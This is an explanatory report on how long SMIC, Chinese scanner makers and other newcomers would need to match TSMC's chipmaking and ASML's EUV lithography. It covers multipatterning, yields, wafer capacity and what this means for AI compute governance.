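# How long new entrants would need to match TSMC's chip fabrication and ASML's EUV lithography

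## What matching TSMC and ASML would mean

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, meaning it makes chips that other companies design. It makes most of the world's most advanced processors, and only Samsung and Intel manufacture at a similar level. All three rely on ASML, a Dutch company that builds lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML is the only company that sells lithography machines that use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. China, Japan, Europe and a few private companies are trying to reproduce some part of what TSMC and ASML do. Estimates of how long that will take range from a few years to a few decades, partly because people define success differently.

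The date matters for AI policy because many proposals for governing AI rely on controlling computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: inspectors can detect large training sites, governments can deny chips to particular buyers, and regulators can count operations. Denial works only while few places make the chips. Ansari also cites an estimate that meters built into AI chips, which could help governments verify a treaty, would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. Work that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034. A country that made advanced chips in quantity before then would have a supply outside the scheme, but if no newcomer did so until the late 2030s, governments would have time to put the meters in place. Even if no newcomer ever appears, more efficient algorithms and training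 spread over many sites could weaken control of computing power.

### How a chip is made

Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon, usually 300 mm across, that each carry dozens or hundreds of chips. The factory, or fab, builds the transistors first and then adds layers of metal wiring on top to connect them.

Most layers go through the same cycle. A deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film, such as metal or an insulator. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive material called photoresist. The wafer then enters the scanner, which shines light through a mask carrying that layer's pattern. Optics shrink the image onto the resist. ASML's *Lithography principles* explains that the machine prints one copy, moves the wafer slightly and prints the next. A chemical bath washes away part of the resist, usually the part the light struck, and an etching tool cuts into the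 film where the resist is gone. Once the remaining resist is removed, the film holds the pattern, and polishing may flatten the surface for the next layer. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times, and a wafer spends about three months in the fab.

Each layer must line up with the one below it to within a few nanometres, an alignment called overlay. Small failures also accumulate. If a chip needed 1,000 steps and each succeeded 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the chips would work. Much of TSMC's advantage lies in making the whole sequence reliable with machines it buys from others, while ASML's lies in one of those machines, the one used for lithography. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that lithography accounted for nearly a quarter of world spending on chipmaking equipment in 2024. It also found that Chinese fabs had replaced many foreign tools for etching,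 deposition and polishing but almost none for lithography.

### Node names and the limits of light

Chipmakers sell each generation of their process under a node name, such as 7 nm or 2 nm. The number once tracked a real dimension on the chip, but now nothing on a 2 nm chip has to measure 2 nm. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports that SMIC, China's leading foundry, has used older lithography to make chips with a smaller gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next, than Intel's 18A process, which Intel presents as a 1.8 nm generation. SMIC's process lacks the other improvements of the newer nodes. Readers can therefore learn little from a newcomer's announcement of "5 nm" without figures for density, speed, power use and yield, the share of chips that work.

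Physics does limit what a scanner can print in a single exposure. ASML gives the rule, the Rayleigh criterion, as:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. In a grid of evenly spaced lines, it is the width of one line, so the pattern repeats every two CDs. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect. k1 accounts for the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25.

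The most relevant older machines are immersion DUV scanners, which use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm. A layer of water between the lens and the wafer raises their numerical aperture to 1.35; in air it would be below 1. Their resolution limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. Standard EUV scanners use 13.5 nm light and have a numerical aperture of 0.33, so their limit is 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 10 nm. The wavelength is 14 times shorter, but the limit improves only 3.5 times because the EUV mirrors have about a quarter of the immersion lens's numerical aperture.

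Production falls short of these limits. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* gives the single-exposure resolution of today's standard EUV machines as 13 nm, which implies a k1 of about 0.32. Chipmakers lower k1 by tuning the illumination and by distorting the pattern on the mask so that the intended pattern prints. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* calls this distortion optical proximity correction.

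A fab without EUV can still print finer patterns through multipatterning, which builds one dense layer from several coarser steps. The simplest form prints and etches every other line, then fills in the missing lines the same way. Another form coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, leaving two narrow walls in its place. This can turn 40 nm lines into 20 nm features, and a second round gets to 10 nm. TSMC started 7 nm production in 2018 using multipatterning with immersion DUV alone. Each round adds deposition and etching steps, usually some extra exposures, and more chances of an overlay error. HotHardware describes the approach as far more expensive than EUV. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the practical limit of multipatterning at 7 nm, or possibly at 5 nm if SMIC can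 raise its yields.

### What "having EUV" can mean

News reports use similar words for very different achievements. A laboratory can build a source that produces EUV light. Steering that light through a complete optical system to expose a wafer is harder, and turning the wafer into a working chip is harder still, because dozens of other layers also have to come out right. High-volume production means making saleable chips steadily, on machines that run day after day with good throughput (wafers processed per hour). A newcomer that gets this far may still pay much more for each good chip and have only a few machines, whereas ASML has shipped hundreds.

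The Hangzhou city government's announcement of an electron-beam machine shows how a true specification can mislead. Officials said the machine had a precision of 0.6 nm and a line width of 8 nm, and Chinese media presented it as a way around ASML. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that the machine draws the pattern point by point, while a scanner projects it from a mask. The machine is therefore useful for research and for making masks, but far too slow to make AI chips in volume.

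China's EUV programme is at the start of this sequence. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese prototype had produced some EUV light, and in the summer of 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* still described it as a prototype that had made no chips. AI Futures Project likens it to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. The table uses that comparison to move ASML's later dates forward by 17 to 19 years, the gap between those machines and the Chinese prototype.

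| Milestone in EUV | ASML and its customers | China, at ASML's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration machine | 2006–2008 | 2025 |
| Full prototype scanner | 2010 | 2027–2029 |
| First scanner for high-volume production ships | 2017 | 2034–2036 |
| First commercial chips, at 7 nm | 2019 | 2036–2038 |
| 5 nm chips in commercial production | 2020 | 2037–2039 |

Only the last row is AI Futures Project's own estimate, and China may move faster or slower than the assumed pace, which is ASML's. The starting point may also make the Chinese machine look more advanced than it is, since ASML's demonstration tools were complete enough to send to customers. Still, two people who agree on every fact could answer "when will China have EUV?" with 2025 and 2039. Vague terms can cause similar confusion. For example, AI Futures Project notes that "pre-commercial" would describe ASML's EUV machines at any time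 from 2006 to 2019.

A forecast of when China will match ASML also needs to specify the type of machine. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the bank UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion DUV systems in two to five years, but thinks EUV tools are unlikely within the next decade. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* covers the EUV forecast, but readers could take "this decade" to end in 2030, about six years before the period UBS meant.

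The last two milestones differ in scale. Tom's Hardware reports that China plans to build about five immersion scanners in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, compared with ASML's 130 a year. Cost matters less to a government that cannot buy the foreign product. Didier Scemama, an analyst at Bank of America, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese lithography was very unlikely to compete with ASML's but could be good enough for China. For control of AI chips, the milestone to watch is therefore high-volume production at meaningful scale, even if every wafer is sold at a loss.

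### A moving target

TSMC's newest node in production is N2, its 2 nm process. On the company's October 2026 earnings call, transcribed by the journalist 张 in *台积电法说会*, managers said that N2 entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025 and brought in 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. They expect annual capacity for the N2 family to more than double in 2027. A16, a version of the 2 nm process that delivers power through the back of the wafer, should enter volume production around the end of 2026, with the first chips on sale about a year later, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026). A14, the next full node, is due in 2028, and A13 and A12 are due in 2029.

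TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that developing a node such as A14, building the capacity and reaching large-scale output now takes five to seven years (TechNews, *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場*, 2026). A rival as skilled as TSMC that began today would therefore reach large-scale output between 2031 and 2033, three to five years after A14 enters production.

ASML has also introduced a new EUV platform, High-NA, its latest, which raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, according to its *Lenses and mirrors*. Tom's Hardware reports that these machines have a resolution of 8 nm in a single exposure and cost $400 million each. TSMC has bought some, but Wei told shareholders in June 2026 that they cost too much to use in production for now, according to CNA's *魏哲家：台積有買High-NA EUV 暫未量產因成本高* (2026). TSMC plans to start using them in production in 2030. Every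 node on its roadmap through 2029 should therefore be made with standard EUV machines, and a newcomer could match TSMC's present chips without a scanner as good as ASML's best.

Matching TSMC at some future date is much harder than making what TSMC makes today. If China reached commercial 5 nm production with its own EUV machines in 2038, it would have the capability TSMC had in 2020. 5 nm production would still be valuable. That node earned 28% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and a country with no other source of such chips would value them more than TSMC's customers do.

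### Three kinds of newcomer

Some newcomers can order scanners from ASML, including European fabs and Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make 2 nm chips. Their difficulty is developing a process that gets good yields from equipment TSMC also owns, then finding customers who will trust them with a design. Elon Musk's Terafab factory project may also belong in this group, though Wei said in October that TSMC was discussing a partnership and would insist on running any shared plant.

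SMIC, by contrast, cannot buy the tools it most needs. In 2019 the Netherlands, under American pressure, blocked the export of what would have been China's first EUV machine, and export controls have kept the technology out since. Later rules also restrict many immersion scanners. SMIC can try to get more out of the machines it already has, or wait for a Chinese supplier and then learn to use a new scanner whose faults nobody has fixed yet.

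Other newcomers want to build the tools. ASML's EUV machines contain more than 100,000 components and its network includes 5,100 suppliers, by AI Futures Project's count. Nikon and Canon, the two Japanese lithography companies, tried to commercialise EUV and failed. The Chinese firms SMEE and Yuliangsheng are still working on immersion scanners, while a separate state-run project with Huawei's involvement built the EUV prototype. In the United States, Substrate hopes to replace EUV with X-ray lithography. Another American firm, xLight, is developing only a new light source for ASML's scanners, so its success would improve ASML's machines without creating a second supplier.

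Chiang Shang-yi, TSMC's former research chief, told Nikkei Asia that ASML's hold on its market is stronger than TSMC's, especially in EUV. The evidence supports him, since Samsung and Intel also make leading-edge chips but nobody else sells an EUV scanner. A company that can buy ASML's scanners, such as Rapidus, has only to match TSMC's fabrication. China has to match both companies, and the two efforts overlap because toolmakers need a capable fab to test their machines on real wafers. Until a Chinese scanner is ready, SMIC's advanced output depends on how far it can push imported immersion machines.

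## SMIC's advanced chips made without EUV machines

SMIC started volume production at 14 nm in late 2019, the year the Netherlands blocked its order for an EUV machine. Six years later it was selling phone processors, made without EUV, that were about as dense as those TSMC made in 2020.

### From 14 nm to N+3

SMIC introduced its 14 nm process about four years after TSMC's equivalent, which TSMC called 16 nm. SMIC named the next generations N+1, N+2 and N+3 instead of giving them nanometre figures.

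Liang Mong Song deserves much of the credit for the early steps. He had led research teams at TSMC and helped Samsung develop its 14 nm process before he joined SMIC as co-chief executive in October 2017. The Chinese press reported that he raised SMIC's 14 nm yield from 3% to 95% in 298 days, but SMIC does not publish its yields, so outsiders cannot check the figure. In December 2020 he offered to resign when SMIC gave a board seat to Chiang Shang-yi, TSMC's former research chief. He wrote in his letter that his engineers had gone from 28 nm to 7 nm in about three years, work that would take most companies a decade, and that 5 nm and 3 nm development was waiting for EUV machines. Liang was defending his record, but SMIC did ship 7 nm chips the following year. He stayed at SMIC, which never received the EUV machines.

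| SMIC process | First chips | Closest TSMC process by density | TSMC production began | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | 2019 | 16 nm | 2015 | 4 years |
| N+1 | 2021 | N7 | 2018 | 3 years |
| N+2 | 2023 | N7 | 2018 | 5 years |
| N+3 | 2025 | N6 | 2020 | 5 years |
| None yet | – | N5 | 2020 | More than 6 years |

The three-year gap for N+1 understates how far SMIC was behind TSMC, because the first known N+1 product was a bitcoin-mining chip, a small and repetitive design that is much easier to make than a phone processor. N+2 is a better basis for comparison because SMIC used it to make the Kirin 9000S, the phone processor that put Huawei back in the high-end market in August 2023. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) gives cell dimensions for N+2 that imply about 93 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the 91 million usually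 quoted for TSMC's N7.

SMIC gained on TSMC until it reached 7 nm but has not narrowed the gap since. TSMC had already shown that immersion DUV alone could produce N7, so SMIC was following a proven route, under a manager who had worked for two of the leading chipmakers. TSMC then used EUV to reach N5. Without EUV machines, SMIC has had to look for its own way to reach a similar density.

### What the Kirin 9030 teardowns found

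N+3 first appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, had earlier found that SMIC used N+2 to make the Kirin X90, a laptop processor rumoured to be a 5 nm chip. The firm's *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the Kirin 9030's process as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, clearly denser than N+2 but much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

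TechInsights shares its measurements only with subscribers, but Ahmad and Wagner of the research firm SemiAnalysis published theirs in June 2026. They cut through a Kirin 9030 Pro and a MediaTek phone chip that TSMC had made on its N6 process, and imaged both with an electron microscope.

| Measurement | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between transistor gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
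| Distance between wires, lowest metal layer | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm |
| Distance between wires, next layer up | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

Designers assemble chips from standard cells, which are small blocks of transistors. The density figure is a weighted average for two common circuits, a simple logic gate and a storage element. TSMC's N5 has about 138 million transistors per square millimetre on the same measure, so SMIC has closed roughly a fifth of the density gap between N6 and N5.

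SMIC's advantage over N6 comes from shorter cells, since its gates are no closer together than TSMC's. Ahmad and Wagner found that SMIC puts the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the transistor, while TSMC's N6 puts it to one side. Each SMIC transistor also has only two fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current. N6 offers a two-fin version too, but TSMC's customers can choose larger three-fin cells where they need speed. Ahmad and Wagner found no three-fin option in the Kirin.

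HotHardware compared the spacing of these wires with that in Intel's 18A, although it called the measurement gate pitch. SMIC's tightest wires are 32.5 nm apart, and those in Intel's Panther Lake processors are 36 nm apart. Intel can space its wires further apart because it delivers power through the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front. Even with its tighter wires, N+3 has 38% fewer transistors per square millimetre than the densest version of 18A.

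The Kirin 9030 Pro performs much worse than the density suggests, about level with Android flagships from three years earlier. Its fastest core runs at 2.75 GHz and does about as much work per clock cycle as a core that Arm, the British chip designer, introduced in 2021. Apple's M1, which TSMC made on N5 in 2020, is 57% faster at a similar 4.5 watts. One of Apple's newer low-power cores outperforms Huawei's fastest core by 20% while using 1 watt, which makes it more than five times as efficient.

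SMIC is only partly responsible for that gap. Huawei designed the cores, and Ahmad and Wagner consider them a few generations old. Better transistors would still help by letting Huawei fit larger cores into the same area and run them at a lower voltage.

### Why some people call N+3 a 5 nm process

Sources disagree mostly about what to measure. ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026) quotes SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng as saying that Chinese logic chips now perform at a level equivalent to 7 nm and 5 nm. Xie cares about whether the system is fast enough, regardless of how the fab made the chips. Gerstl's *Chinese Chip Companies Plan Significant Expansion of Modern Production Technologies* repeats Nikkei Asia's description of SMIC's newer technology as "5-nanometer-like".

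Analysts who measure the chips usually call N+3 a third-generation 7 nm process. By Ahmad and Wagner's figures, its cells are 18% smaller than N+2's, which makes it about 22% denser, compared with a gain of about 50% when TSMC moved from N7 to N5. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* infers from TechInsights' wording that the transistors have barely shrunk. That seems to understate the change, since SemiAnalysis measured a 9.5% reduction in both gate spacing and cell height.

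Huawei gives the density of the Kirin 9030 Pro as 155 million transistors per square millimetre, over a third more than SemiAnalysis measured for N+3. Huawei's figure would make N+3 denser than TSMC's 5 nm process, N5, at 138 million, but the two counts evidently use different methods. The measured density and the M1 comparison both support calling N+3 a 7 nm process.

### How SMIC prints lines finer than its scanners can

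An immersion scanner has a 36 nm limit, so it can print a grid that repeats every 72 nm at best. Production grids are slightly looser, at 76 to 80 nm. Several of N+3's middle wiring layers repeat every 80 to 82 nm, which one exposure can print. Two of the lower layers repeat every 38 and 40 nm, so one round of doubling is barely enough. The lowest layer repeats every 32.5 nm and needs two rounds.

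Ahmad and Wagner's cross-sections are consistent with the following sequence for that layer:

1. The scanner prints a grid of lines that repeats every 130 nm, well within its range.
2. A deposition tool coats the lines with a thin film. An etching tool strips the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the side walls, and another etch removes the original lines. Each line has now become two thin walls, and the grid repeats every 65 nm.
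3. An etch copies the walls into the material below. The fab coats and strips these new lines in the same way, which brings the grid down to 32.5 nm.
4. The grid still consists of long, unbroken lines, whereas a circuit needs short wires. The scanner therefore exposes the wafer again, at least once, to mark where each wire should stop.
5. A final etch cuts trenches into the insulator, and copper fills them to form the wires.

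SMIC appears to make the transistor fins the same way, starting from a grid that repeats every 128 nm. A standard EUV scanner can print a grid that repeats every 26 nm, so it could in principle pattern any of these layers in one exposure.

The great advantage of doubling over printing alternate lines in separate exposures is that the fab does not have to align one set of lines with another, because the walls form on the lines themselves. But if the first lines are slightly too wide or the film slightly too thick, the gaps between the final wires become uneven. Ahmad and Wagner measured wires in the lowest layer that alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width. They also found that this layer's trenches narrow more towards the bottom than those in the layers above, partly because they are so tightly packed.

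The cuts and the vertical connections between layers still depend on overlay. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, export rules keep China from buying scanners with an overlay accuracy better than 1.5 nm, while ASML's best machines achieve less than 1 nm. Two exposures that each miss by 1.5 nm in opposite directions end up 3 nm apart, almost a tenth of the distance between neighbouring wires. Tom's Hardware warns that such errors can make yield collapse suddenly, because a misplaced cut breaks the circuit, whereas a slightly misshapen transistor only runs slower.

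The extra steps also add time and expense. An EUV layer needs one exposure and one main etch, while the sequence above needs at least two exposures, two film depositions and about half a dozen etches. In the earlier example of a chip that needs 1,000 steps, adding 200 would cut the share of chips that work from 37% to 30%. Each added exposure also takes scanner time that could have gone to another wafer, and SMIC cannot freely buy more scanners.

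TSMC made N7 chips profitably with multipatterning, so the technique does not necessarily lead to poor yields. But even the lowest layer of wiring in TSMC's N6 needs only one round of doubling, and SMIC has taken multipatterning beyond the point at which TSMC began to use EUV.

### What the yields probably are

A simple formula, the Poisson model, relates yield to the size of the chip:

Y = exp(−A × D)

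A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. If defects land at random, the average chip has A × D of them, and the formula gives the chance that a chip has none. Real defects tend to cluster, and designers can include spare circuits, so the share of large chips that work is usually somewhat higher than the formula predicts.

| Chip area | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.25 defects per cm² | 0.5 defects per cm² |
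|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² (phone chip) | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 4 cm² (medium AI chip) | 67% | 37% | 14% |
| 6 cm² (large AI chip) | 55% | 22% | 5% |

A mature leading-edge process has roughly 0.1 defects per square centimetre. A fab with 0.5 defects per square centimetre could still run a reasonable business making phone chips, but it would throw away 19 of every 20 large AI chips.

Most published estimates of SMIC's yield on AI chips are near 20%. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* takes that figure for 7 nm from CSIS, an American think tank. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026 as China accelerates domestic hardware* reports that about four in five of the chips SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI processors, miss their targets. An earlier report gave 20% for Huawei's Ascend 910B, but Tom's Hardware's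 *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* doubted it on the grounds that nobody could afford to make the chip at such a yield. That objection is weaker when the buyer has no alternative and the government wants the chips at almost any price. None of these estimates includes data from the fab, and they may share sources.

A 20% yield looks less disastrous given the size of the dies. Huawei's 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, contains two main dies (single pieces of silicon) of about 6.65 cm² each. By the formula, a 20% yield at that size implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. The true defect density would be lower if some of the chips failed for being too slow, as some of Cambricon's did. At 0.24, a phone processor the size of the Kirin 9030, about 1.4 cm², would yield around 70%. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, even TSMC would lose about half of its 6.65 cm² dies. On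 these assumptions, SMIC gets 40% as many good large dies from a wafer as TSMC would.

Huawei has already moved to smaller dies, and the research group Epoch AI suggests yield is the likely reason. Epoch notes that the Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 4 cm², while the 910C used two of 6.65 cm². TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, but the 950 relies much more on SMIC. At 0.24 defects per square centimetre, the smaller die would yield about 38%, so each wafer would provide almost twice as much working silicon as with the larger die, without any improvement in SMIC's process. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* also identifies small dies joined by advanced packaging as a way for Chinese firms to reach workable yields.

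### How many wafers SMIC can make

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts capacity for 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls this estimate conservative. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025. But in February 2026 Nikkei's sources put China's output of such chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

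The lower figure describes output and the higher ones describe capacity, which may explain part of the difference, since a new line takes time to reach full production. Wccftech calculates that 50,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield would be enough for 400,000 of Huawei's 910C AI chips a month. By the same arithmetic, 20,000 wafers would be enough for 160,000.

Both numbers assume that SMIC makes nothing else, but phone chips take up a good share of its production. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. That is about 2.6 million a month since August 2023. If each wafer gave 300 working phone chips, Huawei's phones would need nearly 9,000 wafers a month. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*,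 describe 15 companies competing for what SMIC can supply.

People in the industry describe far higher targets for the next few years. Nikkei's sources gave a target of 100,000 wafers within one to two years, at least five times Nikkei's estimate of current output, and another 500,000 by 2030. UBS had heard of a goal of 150,000 to 160,000 a month by the end of 2027, according to a note quoted in Improve the News' *Will SMIC begin mass production of 5nm or 5nm-class logic chips*. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, predicted a severe shortage of capacity across the industry in 2027 that would last until at least the middle of 2028, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

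Some of the new capacity should come from Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group. Its subsidiary Huali began work on a 7 nm process in Shanghai in 2025 with help from Huawei, according to *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. Huali planned capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer that lost access to TSMC in 2023, was already using the line to prototype a chip.

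The plant's most advanced products until then were 22 and 28 nm chips, so Huali was trying to skip a generation in about two years. Reuters could not find out how. Ahmad and Wagner say the government directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to Huali. If they are right, a fab with access to a working process can get to a first production line much faster than one that has to develop its own. Huali's yields are unknown, and a few thousand wafers would add little to SMIC's output. The more important effect is on export controls, because restrictions that name SMIC are less effective when other fabs can run the same process.

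### Stacking chips to avoid finer printing

Huawei has also looked for performance gains outside the printing process. Its LogicFolding method builds a processor by stacking two dies face to face and joining them with copper connections 1.5 micrometres apart. A signal that once crossed several millimetres of chip can now take a short vertical path. Shorter wires need less energy and cause less delay, so the chip can run faster or at a lower voltage.

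The first such chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in September 2026. Huawei says it has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million, and runs at up to 3.1 GHz, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip, debuts new Mate XT 2* (2026). 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) cites a paper by He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip business, which reports that at equal performance the main processor cores use 41% less power and the AI cores 66% less. It also cites an estimate by the bank Bernstein that the chip cut Huawei's gap to Apple from about four years to three.

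The reported density rose partly because Huawei counts the transistors in both dies but the area of only one. Spread over two layers, 238 million comes to 119 million per layer, lower than the 155 million Huawei claims for the older chip. The density per layer fell partly because the lower die seems to use the older N+2 process. After a laboratory commissioned by the video channel Geekerwan cut the chip open, Bùi reported in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that most of the main core's computing circuits are on an N+3 die, with its cache memory directly beneath on an N+2 die. Neither company has confirmed which processes the dies use.

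That arrangement resembles the stacked cache that AMD, the American chip designer, already sells, though Huawei's connections are much denser. Because the lower die holds mostly cache and input-output circuits, Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, asks how much logic Huawei has stacked. Huawei's plans describe splitting the logic itself between layers, which would be harder and could bring larger gains.

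Stacking also uses more wafers, which China is short of. The two dies measure about 1.2 cm² each, so the chip needs some 70% more silicon than the Kirin 9030 Pro. At 0.24 defects per square centimetre, each die would yield about 75%. Because both dies have to work, only 56% of the pairs would be good if Huawei bonded them without testing them first, before any losses in bonding. Bernstein lists yield and heat as the unsolved problems. Heat should be a greater obstacle in AI accelerators, which use far more power than phone chips.

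TSMC's customers can also stack chips, and they start with better ones. Using Huawei's counting method, Ahmad and Wagner calculated a density of 460 million transistors per square millimetre for an AMD accelerator due in 2026, which stacks a TSMC N2 die on an N3P die. They put Huawei's 2031 goal at 295 million. LogicFolding improves what China can do with SMIC's processes, but it does not close the gap with companies that can combine stacking with EUV.

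### How far the route can go

Ahmad and Wagner describe two more generations that SMIC might reach without EUV. A hypothetical N+4 would shorten the cells to 198 nm and space the gates 54 nm apart, for a density of about 138 million transistors per square millimeter, equal to TSMC's N5. At least one more wiring layer, and probably two, would need two rounds of pattern doubling. Each change is plausible, since Intel reached a similar gate spacing without EUV, but SMIC would have to make them all work together. A hypothetical N+5 would move the power connections to the back of the wafer and reach about 164 million, similar to the faster, less dense version of Intel's 18A, at a much higher cost. Ahmad and Wagner expect shrinking beyond that to become unattractive.

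AI Futures Project is only slightly more pessimistic. It puts SMIC's practical limit at 7 nm but accepts that SMIC might reach 5 nm with better yields.

Neither forecast gives a date for N+4, but SMIC's record suggests a rough earliest date. Phones with N+3 chips came out 27 months after phones with N+2 chips, and Ahmad and Wagner expect the next step to take longer. That would put N+4 in 2028 or later, at least eight years after TSMC's N5, and make N+5 unlikely before 2030. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said in October 2026 that China was developing its own EUV machines, but he gave no date for them. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) describes LogicFolding as a way to compensate until those machines are ready.

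Over the next few years, China's supply of AI chips will depend more on the number of good wafers than on whether SMIC reaches N+4. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a month at today's density would multiply China's output by five, while N+4 would fit only about a fifth more transistors on each wafer and would probably lower the yield at first. That expansion would require many more immersion scanners, which SMIC would have to get from ASML despite the export rules or buy from the Chinese makers whose first machines it is now testing.

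## China's home-built immersion scanners

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has worked on lithography machines since 2002. In 2015 a state advisory committee set China the goal of producing immersion DUV scanners by 2025 and EUV scanners by 2030, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. A Chinese company reportedly began building immersion scanners in small numbers in 2026, but no fab has yet reported making saleable chips with one.

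### SMEE's search for buyers

SMEE has sold mostly to makers of older chips. It does best in i-line machines, which print with 365 nm light, but CSIS puts its share of that world market at only 4%. Its most advanced product on sale is the SSA600 series, a dry scanner that uses 193 nm light without the layer of water found in immersion scanners and prints features of about 90 nm.

SMEE had an SSA600 prototype in 2011, but the machine never achieved sustained sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Another Tom's Hardware article describes it as in mass production in May 2025. Both articles may be right if SMEE can mass-produce the machine but few fabs want it.

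In 2023 SMEE announced an immersion scanner, the SSA/800, for making 28 nm chips. No fab has deployed it. State media deleted a report that SMEE had successfully developed the machine, and a shareholder retracted a similar claim. The "28 nm" in such announcements refers to a node, roughly the most advanced one that a fab can reach without multipatterning. All immersion scanners with a numerical aperture of 1.35 have the same resolution limit, so a "28 nm machine" and a "7 nm machine" differ mainly in overlay, speed and reliability.

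A government contract from December 2025 gives a better idea of what SMEE can reliably build. The buyer paid about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a scanner that uses 248 nm light and has a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm. That overlay is ten times looser than the 1.5 nm at which export rules block China from buying foreign machines.

### Yuliangsheng and Aishengna

The first home-built immersion scanner to reach a leading Chinese fab came from Yuliangsheng, a company founded in Shanghai in 2022 and affiliated with SiCarrier, an equipment maker backed by Huawei. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing the machine, codenamed Mount Everest, and aimed to bring it into a production line from 2027. The newspaper compared it with ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008. Yuliangsheng may have delivered three machines to fabs by the end of 2025, though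 nobody has confirmed this.

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion scanners, with about five machines planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. ASML's shares fell by more than 8% that day. The next day, Potkin (2026), writing for Reuters, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, citing one anonymous source.

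Aishengna dates from August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) from two state-owned shareholders. It has no website and shares a registered address with Yuliangsheng. Potkin's source said it had taken in teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Digital Citizen's *Shanghai Aishengna Reportedly Leads China's Push Into Domestic DUV Lithography* describes a division of labour in which SMEE keeps the older types of machine, but it relies on unofficial information. A merger would fit the consolidation that a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other chip companies urged in March 2026, when they called China's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak".

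Aishengna's machines use 193 nm light, like the ASML scanners that SMIC already runs. Some outlets wrongly called Aishengna's machines EUV. Five machines a year is also too few to call "mass production".

| | Aishengna | ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners in 2026 | About 5 | About 130 |
| Immersion scanners in 2027 | About 20 planned | About 170, if output rises with planned capacity |
| Wafers per hour | Not published | 330 |
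| Overlay | Not published | 2.5 nm |

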